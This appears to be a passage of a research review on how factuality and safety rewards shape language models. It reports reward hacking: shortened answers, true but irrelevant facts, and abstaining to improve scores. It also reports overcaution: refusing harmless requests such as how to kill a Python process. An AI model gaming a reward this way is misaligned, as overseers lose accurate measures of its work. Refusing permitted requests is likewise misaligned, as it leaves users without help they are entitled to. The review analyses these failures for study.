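Training for truthfulness alone produced the highest FActScore and the lowest recall, and the judge usually preferred the untrained model. Choosing by FActScore alone would therefore have meant picking the wrong model. All the trained versions had a penalty for long answers, so that penalty alone can't explain the difference between them. On LongFact, however, the model trained for truthfulness alone had slightly higher recall than the untrained one.

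*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) describes two ways a model can exploit a factuality reward. It can give much shorter answers, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty, or it can give true facts that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of the paper's early models said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

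Their reward has a term for each problem. With S supported claims out of T,

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + a × log(1 + S) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first term is close to precision, the second pays for detail, and the third for relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights a and b, and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

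| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
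| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the model trained only on precision gave more supported claims than before. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives a single true claim a score of only 0.5 and ten true claims 0.91. A short answer could still score well, since three true claims and nothing else would earn 0.75, slightly more than the trained model's average, but the model didn't learn to do that. The paper's evidence for shorter answers comes from the model that imitated its own most precise answers, which gained 11 points of precision but lost a quarter of its supported claims.

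The ablation is much better evidence for irrelevance. Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were true but irrelevant. F1@K would not have detected this, because it counts any supported claim towards K. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% with little loss of precision, and Chen and colleagues use that version as their main model.

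Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method and four others. They gave Chen and colleagues' method about a tenth of its original training, so this is a weak test of the full method. Precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points, and supported claims fell slightly. They also found that the method's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the model's biographies contained some. But for every method that gave long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained such claims, so it's not clear that this reward caused them.

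Near-empty answers can have high precision but a low F1@K, as another of the five methods, FAITH, shows. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims and had the highest precision of all the models, at 37%, but their F1@K was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model. On more general questions, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims. Its precision was 10% when these answers counted as zero and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left them out. The model learned to give three-word answers by imitating short ones before it was trained on any reward, so this wasn't reward hacking.

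### Length and answer rate on a leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a public leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising. Refusals to summarise an article don't count towards a model's hallucination rate, so the leaderboard also lists each model's answer rate and the average length of its summaries.

A hallucination rate can be misleading without the answer rate. In a copy of the August 2025 table on Ecosyste.ms, Kimi-K2-Instruct hallucinated in 1.1% of its summaries and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 0.7%, so they look almost equally good. But Kimi summarised only 89.5% of the articles, while Gemini summarised 100%. Out of every 100 articles, Kimi produced about 89 summaries without a detected hallucination and Gemini about 99. The table doesn't include Kimi's reasons for refusing, so this isn't evidence that it had learned to refuse as a way to avoid mistakes.

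Average length is less informative. It would reveal a model that wrote five-word summaries, but a model that copied the first 70 words of every article would have summaries of normal length, a perfect answer rate and hardly any hallucinations.

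## Can a model look truthful by declining to answer?

A model has less room to drop details when a question has one short answer than when it writes a long biography, but it can still decline to answer. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. They point out that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also scored informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

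The models tested are long obsolete, but the results show why the second score was needed. The best one, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, so nearly two thirds of the truthful ones were uninformative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often it was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompts that made it more truthful mostly made it less committal.

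TruthfulQA's best-known finding was that larger models were generally less truthful. They were also more informative, so the smaller models owed part of their lead to saying less. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Saying less can't fully explain the lead, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't decline.

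### When is it worth answering?

Selective prediction is the study of models that choose which questions to answer. Researchers describe such a model by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those answers. If they can measure the model's confidence, they can have it answer only when its confidence is above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises coverage and usually raises the error rate too. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every cutoff gives a curve, and a developer has to choose a point on it.

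The scoring rule determines when a model should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining earns 0 (Che and colleagues used this rule, writing λ for c). Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 9, when it is more than 90% likely. With c = 0, it should always answer.

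Take an invented model facing 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 easy questions, 70% on each of 30 medium ones, and 20% on each of 30 hard ones. These are its average results:

| Questions attempted | Right | Wrong | Error rate among attempts | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 20 |
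| Easy and medium | 59 | 11 | 16% | 59 | 48 | −40 |
| All | 65 | 35 | 35% | 65 | 30 | −250 |

The best policy is to answer everything when c = 0, skip the hard questions when c = 1, and answer only the easy ones when c = 9.

This assumes the model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The three models below know the same things but differ in confidence, and each applies the threshold rule to its own confidence.

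| Model | Confidence on easy, medium, hard | Result with c = 1 | Result with c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95%, 70%, 20% | Skips hard, scores 48 | Answers only easy, scores 20 |
| Overconfident | 99%, 92%, 60% | Answers all, scores 30 | Skips hard, scores −40 |
| Underconfident | 80%, 40%, 10% | Answers only easy, scores 36 | Answers none, scores 0 |

All three models have the same curve, because the curve depends only on how a model ranks the questions. With c = 1, poor calibration lowers the score by 12 to 18 points. With c = 9, the overconfident model scores worse than a model that knows nothing and always abstains, and the underconfident model always abstains. A heavy penalty is therefore risky unless the developer knows that the model's confidence is reliable. If it isn't, training the model to abstain may be the easiest way to improve its score.

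### Grading on accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests have the opposite fault. Accuracy is the score with c = 0, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They point out that a model that always guesses gets higher accuracy than an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure, because some of the guesses are right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

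"Why Language Models Hallucinate" notes that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates. Such a model could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The hard part is avoiding falsehoods while still answering most of what people ask.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how a simple method for reducing errors scores on accuracy. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows results without and then with the method. The shares of wrong and declined answers follow from the published scores for c = 0 and c = 1.

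| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 7 → 14 |

The method removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right one it lost. Accuracy still fell for all four models, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy would drop it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty is enough.

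Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so the model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk. The models abstained more when told of a higher penalty, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-checking method, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them. They behaved like the overconfident model above. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is limited because real users rarely say how bad a mistake would be.

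### Training models to admit ignorance

The same scoring rules can serve as rewards. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They compared this with a two-valued reward, in which abstaining also earned −1. The two-valued reward gives a model no reason to abstain, because a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer.

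As with the refusing tutor, the effect of the three-valued reward depends on the other answers in the group. Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose during training in groups with no right answer and fell in groups with at least one.

They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above (1 + *a*) ÷ 2, which gives the thresholds in the second column. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answers using retrieved documents.

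| Reward for abstaining | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (two-valued) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

After TruthRL training, the model gave more right answers than before and fewer than half as many wrong ones, so it didn't lower its error rate just by declining to answer. Compared with training on the two-valued reward, TruthRL produced 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones.

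Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 gave the fewest wrong answers, but it reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong ones by only 3.6. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, although the reward encouraged it. About 63% of the answers the model gave up would have been right, and answering scored better than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

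TruthRL's results on harder questions are less impressive. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score without retrieved documents rose from −68.8 to −1.7, but nearly all of the improvement came from declining more often. The trained model declined 91% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Always declining would have scored higher, at 0. Declining may well be the right response from a model that can answer so few of the questions correctly, and the model did become somewhat more selective, with its error rate among attempts falling from 91% to 60%.

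The training didn't always lead the model to refuse nearly every question, even when answering lost points on average. On CRAG without documents, the same Qwen model scored −17.4 before training. Afterwards it still attempted about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. This kind of reward can therefore cause the collapse that Che and colleagues produced, but it doesn't always do so.

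The clearest failure in the paper comes from a method that TruthRL was competing against. R-Tuning finds questions that a model never gets right in 256 attempts, relabels them with "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate those labels along with the correct answers to the other questions. Wei and colleagues tested the resulting model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the questions in training:

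| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning produces by far the lowest share of wrong answers, but it makes the model useless, because the model now declines problems it could mostly solve before and gets 73% of its few attempts wrong. This isn't reward hacking, since R-Tuning trains the model to imitate labels and uses no reward. But a developer who selected models by their share of wrong answers would still choose this one.

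### Refusing when the evidence is missing

Some questions should go unanswered because the documents supplied with them don't contain the answer. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B to recognise such cases. They made unanswerable copies of questions by replacing the supporting documents with irrelevant ones. The reward treated a refusal as correct for the unanswerable copies and wrong for the originals.

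One model was trained with a standard reward, and another with an extra term that favoured reasoning a separate model rated more relevant to the question than any single document. The table shows averages over four question sets.

| Model | Refuses when evidence is missing | Refuses when evidence is present | Right when evidence is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63% | 10% | 43% |
| Standard reward | 95% | 36% | 49% |
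| With relevance term | 90% | 28% | 54% |

The standard reward looks best in the first column alone, but Rajapakse and de Rijke attribute its 95% largely to over-refusal. The relevance term reduced over-refusal, but the model trained with it still wrongly refused almost three times as often as the untrained one.

The reward partly explains this. Suppose the model assigns probability u to the evidence being missing, and gets a fraction a of answerable questions right. A refusal is correct with probability u, and an answer with probability (1 − u)a, so refusing is more likely to be correct when u > a ÷ (1 + a). For a model that gets half of the answerable questions right, that threshold is one third, so refusing is often the better choice even when the evidence is probably there. A model that is worse at reading the documents gains more from refusing.

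A developer could easily miss the problem by testing on familiar questions. On the question set used for training, with only relevant documents supplied, the standard reward raised wrongful refusals from 7% to 11%. On StrategyQA, where the documents often don't state the reasoning directly, wrongful refusals rose from 9% to 64%. With irrelevant documents mixed in, the model refused 92% of the StrategyQA questions. That set has only 229 questions, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance. As with R-Tuning, the worst over-refusal appeared on questions unlike those in training.

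### What a low hallucination rate can hide

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that reports both kinds of fault. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. It has three scores:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
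- The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with c = 1.
- The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.

Hallucination rates vary widely between leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis's announcement *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4% in the ranking on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy.

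This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

GPT-6.2 Astra would get about 15% of all questions wrong if its accuracy were 75%, and about 30% if its accuracy were 50%. Its accuracy can't be much above 77%, because the three highest accuracies, from 77% to 79%, all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2.

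Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy must be lower than that. Its net score is also outside the top three, and the third-highest score is 64. With its hallucination rate of 4%, an accuracy of 66% would give a net score of about 65, so its accuracy is probably no higher than 65%. That would mean it doesn't correctly answer at least a third of the questions, and in nearly all of those cases it abstains or gives only a partial answer.

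Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, nearly the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The rate is high partly because it is calculated over only the 21% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

When a model's rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, the rate can get worse as the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 38. Its rate is 12 ÷ (12 + 38) = 24%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to skip, it still gets 12 wrong, but its rate rises to 12 ÷ (12 + 18) = 40%.

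At the other extreme, a model that always abstains has a rate of 0%. No leading model does this, but some very small ones may come close. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models that small can't store many facts, so it presumably declined most of the questions. If it answered 5% correctly, for example, it would have abstained or given partial answers on about 94%.

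Accuracy alone misleads in the other direction, because it treats a wrong answer the same as a refusal. In another ranking from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of only 20. It therefore answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 86% of the questions it didn't get right, a figure known as the hallucination rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score, 33, but was not among the three most accurate models.

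Even the net score depends on a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is, which sets the penalty c. With c = 1, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Argon. With c = 9, which might suit questions about drug doses, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini 4 Argon would score about 52 if its accuracy were 65%, and slightly above zero even if its accuracy were only 30%.

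## Does safety training reward refusing harmless requests?

Safety training has sometimes rewarded refusing harmless requests, at least indirectly. In Anthropic's early work on chat assistants, raters favoured evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant then also avoided questions that were merely controversial. Newer models still refuse some harmless requests, but it's harder to tell how much of this comes from the reward.

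### What the raters rewarded

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trained the assistant in the title. People compared pairs of responses, a second model (the preference model) learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

The comparisons came from two tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to elicit harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one so that the preference model could learn to favour the other. A response that declines to engage will rarely be the more harmful of the two, so these comparisons almost always favoured refusing.

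The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on comparisons for one goal did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Training on a mixture of both fixed this, and the paper describes the resulting assistant as very helpful and much less harmful than one trained only to help.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, were less positive about the same work later that year. They reported that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They blamed the crowdworkers' preference for evasive replies to harmful inputs. They warned that unless this changed, training harder for harmlessness would produce "a model that simply refuses to be helpful".

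Training also rewarded helpfulness, but mostly on ordinary requests, so the assistant had no reason to refuse someone a recipe. It had little incentive to risk a real answer when a question resembled the crowdworkers' provocations, which would explain why the evasiveness appeared on controversial questions.

Constitutional AI replaced the human harm comparisons with a model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles:

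1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt.
2. The model criticises its own answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it, usually several times.
3. The researchers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a model picks the better one according to a principle.
5. These choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, train the preference model that supplies the reward.

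In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The rewritten answer declines but still engages with the request, calling it an invasion of privacy and advising against it.

The researchers also told the crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to the older ones, and it was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison was a little unfair to the older harmless assistant, because nobody had asked its original raters to penalise evasiveness. The new instruction narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between that assistant and the one trained only to help.

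Less evasiveness doesn't necessarily mean less over-refusal, though. A polite refusal with a good explanation is still a mistake if the request was harmless.

### Harmless prompts that look risky

*XSTest* (2023) measures over-refusal with safe questions that look like unsafe ones. It also includes similar questions that are unsafe. One safe question is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A Llama 2 model replied that it couldn't help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

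*OR-Bench* (2024) generates such prompts automatically, which makes a much larger test possible. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists. Its examples of questions that a model should answer include one about Harry Potter's criminal history and one from a shop owner about common shoplifting methods. The second is less clear-cut, since a thief could also claim to own a shop.

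### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested 24 models on newly generated prompts, which the models couldn't have seen in training. A judge decided how often each model handled harmful prompts safely, by refusing or giving a safe response, and how often it answered harmless prompts near the boundary. These are some of the results:

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
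|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.7% | 98.7% |

Models with higher safety scores usually refused more harmless prompts. The rank correlation between the two was 0.836, where 1 would mean both measures put the models in the same order. The Qwen 3.5 models, a typical case, handled 98–99% of harmful prompts safely but answered only 78–84% of harmless ones.

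The correlation is probably weaker than 0.836. Recalculating it from the published scores of all 24 models gives about 0.77. Five of those are Qwen 3.5 models with nearly identical results, and leaving them out lowers the correlation to about 0.63. Some models are also clear exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on both measures, and GPT-4o refused more harmless prompts than Gemma-3-27B despite having a lower safety score.

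Individual safety scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. When Deniz and colleagues compared two judges, the judges ranked the models almost identically but gave them different safety scores. One rated 42% of GPT-4o's responses to harmful prompts as safe and the other 93%, partly because the second judge's policy doesn't cover harms such as manipulation. Some models' scores are also inconsistent within the paper. Gemma-3-27B's safety score is 85.5% in the main results and 13.5% in the comparison of judges, although the main judge is the same in both.

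*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models using over 7 million responses to prompts from four benchmarks. It found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. If refusing more made models safer, the correlation should be clearly negative.

| Model | Harmless refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful complied with (OR-Bench) | Harmless refused (XSTest) |
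|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from one model. Airavata, a small model for Indian languages, refused far more harmless prompts than any other and still complied with many harmful ones. Without it, the published OR-Bench results give a correlation of about −0.38. A trade-off would produce a negative correlation, but with so few models this one could be due to chance. The two studies also tested mostly different models, and many of those in the audit complied with hardly any of the harmful prompts. This leaves little variation in compliance, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

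The audit shows that a model can over-refuse and still be unsafe, like Airavata, or do well on both measures, like Qwen2.5-7B. A developer therefore can't infer either rate from the other.

A model's measured rate of refusing harmless prompts also depends heavily on the benchmark. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but under 2% of those in XSTest, while Teuken refused more than twice as many in XSTest as in OR-Bench. Deniz and colleagues found that models' OR-Bench scores agreed fairly well with their own measure of over-refusal (a rank correlation of 0.78), while XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with it that could easily be due to chance.

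Over-refusal is easier to measure consistently than harmful compliance, at least once someone has chosen the prompts, because the results depend less on the choice of judge. Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families. The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B's measured rate of compliance with a set of harmful prompts was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The judges differed mainly on responses with disclaimers or indirect help.

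### An experiment that changed the reward

Finished models differ in training data, instructions and much else, so comparing them can't establish why they refuse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* is more informative because it trained the same models with different rewards. The models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A third group of requests was ambiguous, with low or medium risk.

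The first reward, R1, is the one mentioned earlier that deliberately encourages over-refusal. It depends only on the type of request and whether the response contains a typical refusal phrase, such as "I cannot":

| Request | Refuse | Answer | Advantage of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +6.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

Suppose the model knows that a request is either risky or harmless, and gives it a probability p of being risky. The expected rewards are

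refuse: 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5,

answer: −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p.

Refusing earns more when p, the probability that a request is risky, is above one third. A model that maximises this reward would therefore refuse a request with a 40% chance of being risky, even though the request is probably harmless. On ambiguous requests, refusing always earns 1.5 more.

A length penalty of 0.01 per word makes refusing even more attractive. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, the answer's penalty is 0.9 larger, and the threshold falls from 33% to about 23%.

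The mix of training examples also favoured refusal slightly. The set without ambiguous requests contained 415 harmless requests and 234 risky ones (36%). Ignoring length, a policy that always refused would earn an average reward of 0.12 per request, and one that always answered would earn −0.12. A policy that perfectly distinguished harmless from risky requests would earn 2.04, so a capable model still had a strong incentive to do the task properly. With ambiguous requests added, always refusing would earn 0.72 and always answering would earn about 0.

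The second reward, R2, changed the score for refusing an ambiguous request to −0.2 before weighting, while answering it still earned +0.5. R2 also added up to 3 points for using the words of a reference response, which was a real answer for harmless requests and a short refusal for risky ones. A third reward, R3, added credit for mentioning things in the image, which it checked by matching keywords.

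The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with GRPO. A much larger model then judged whether each response was a hack, which included needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers that ignored the question. The table shows the share of hacks:

| Model size (parameters) | R1 | R2 | R3 | R2, with ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 30.6% |
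| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 19.9% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 19.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 15.8% |

R1 produced the most hacks at every model size, and adding ambiguous requests to the data raised the smallest model's hack rate under R1 to 48.1%. The models also refused more when the data included ambiguous requests, especially under R1. Larger models hacked less, perhaps because they were better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Under R1, however, the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than its responses before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% under R2.

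These figures include other kinds of bad response that the judge counted, as well as refusals. Some hacks may have come from the starting models. To check this, the researchers looked only at responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same request. In several of the R1 and R2 runs, hacks were more common among these responses than overall, which is good evidence that training on the reward created some of them.

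R2 also improves on R1 in the first three columns of results, which exclude the ambiguous requests. On these other requests, R2's direct rewards for refusing and answering give a threshold of about 36%, barely higher than before, so most of the improvement there probably came from rewarding the content of the answer. R3 did slightly worse than R2 at every size, presumably because a model can name objects in an image without answering the question.

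The experiment shows that a reward can cause over-refusal, even in models that answer most requests at first, but not that companies use rewards like R1.

### Would more harmless examples fix it?

Models may also refuse harmless requests because their training data contains too few harmless requests that look harmful. If nearly every training example about weapons ends in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse anything about weapons.

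Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three older chat models on 500 requests paired with correct responses: 200 harmful requests, 200 plainly harmless ones, and 100 harmless ones that looked risky. They also tested their own method, GOAL, on the same examples. Each cell below shows results for the original model, then ordinary fine-tuning, then GOAL.

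| Model | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench-Hard) | Harmful prompts handled safely (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26% → 66% → 77% | 96% → 96% → 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20% → 59% → 73% | 96% → 97% → 97% |
| Gemma-7B | 62% → 58% → 70% | 90% → 96% → 97% |

Training on a few hundred examples greatly improved the Llama models. The models also improved on two sets of harmless prompts that weren't in the training data, so they had learned more than the style of one benchmark. But the researchers didn't test fine-tuning without the 100 confusing examples, so it's unclear how much those contributed. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B still refused about a third of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and Gemma-7B refused slightly more than before.

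A shortage of harmless examples also can't explain the hacks under R1. About 88% of the examples in the first stage of that training were harmless, as were 64% of those used for reinforcement learning without ambiguous requests. Those examples may not have been confusing enough to teach the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. But if the reward favors refusing ambiguous requests, adding more of them would teach the model to refuse.

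### Do models just react to alarming words?

*XSTest* attributes over-refusal to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. The refusal to help kill a Python process is hard to explain any other way. Words about identity can have a similar effect. In the audit by Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying its reply might seem discriminatory.

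But some refusals involve no obviously dangerous word. The same model declined to help create a website for debatable content focused on free speech. Airavata's results also suggest that dangerous words don't explain every refusal, since it answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions but refused many of OR-Bench's.

Reliance on words is also compatible with the other explanations. It helps predict which harmless requests a model will refuse, but it doesn't explain why training failed to correct the mistake. If the reward penalizes false refusals only slightly, training does little to teach the model the difference between killing a person and killing a computer process.

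Chen and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could produce such mistakes even when every label is correct. For a harmless request x, they measure the model's preference for refusing as

m = log(probability of refusing x) − log(probability of the helpful answer to x).

Training on harmful requests changes m as a side effect. For a small learning rate η, the change after one update is approximately

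η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm.

Here g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful examples, meaning the direction in which training on them changes the model's weights. The gradients for refusing x and for answering it are g_refuse and g_help. If g_harm is more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse x.

This pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B. Gradients from harmful examples were very similar, so their effects added up, while gradients from confusing harmless examples varied more. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of request were easy to tell apart in its middle layers but overlapped more in later ones. The evidence about representations comes from two-dimensional plots, which can hide real differences.

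GOAL provides a stronger test. When training on a confusing harmless example, it removes the part of the update that lies along the main directions shared by the harmful examples. It also separately trains the model to keep the two kinds of request apart. With the same training examples, the first change alone raised Llama-2-7B's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 66% to 72%. Interactions between updates therefore seem to be part of the problem, though a smaller part than whatever ordinary fine-tuning fixed.

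### Over-refusal without a new reward

Models can start refusing harmless requests without any further training. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tested models as agents that use software tools. GPT-4o and GPT-5 initially refused no tasks, harmful or harmless. After the researchers added a safety prompt and a tool for refusing, both models refused over 90% of harmful tasks, but also 19% (GPT-4o) and 24% (GPT-5) of harmless ones. Earlier training must have shaped how the models responded to the prompt, but the change involved no new reward.

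The researchers also trained four open models with a reward based on which of two attempts a judge found safer and more appropriate. Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks before training and 19% after, while Qwen3-4B's refusal rate rose from 13% to 23%. These results suggest that a reward's effect on refusal depends on where the model starts, although most of them come from one training run per model.

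One of their tests measured how often agents leaked private information, and the two models tested improved for different reasons. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32% overall, but only from 42% to 41% among its helpful responses, and its average helpfulness fell. Most of its apparent gain in privacy therefore came with less helpful responses. Qwen2.5-7B leaked less even when it was helpful, and its helpfulness rose slightly.

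### Could false refusals be a deliberate choice?

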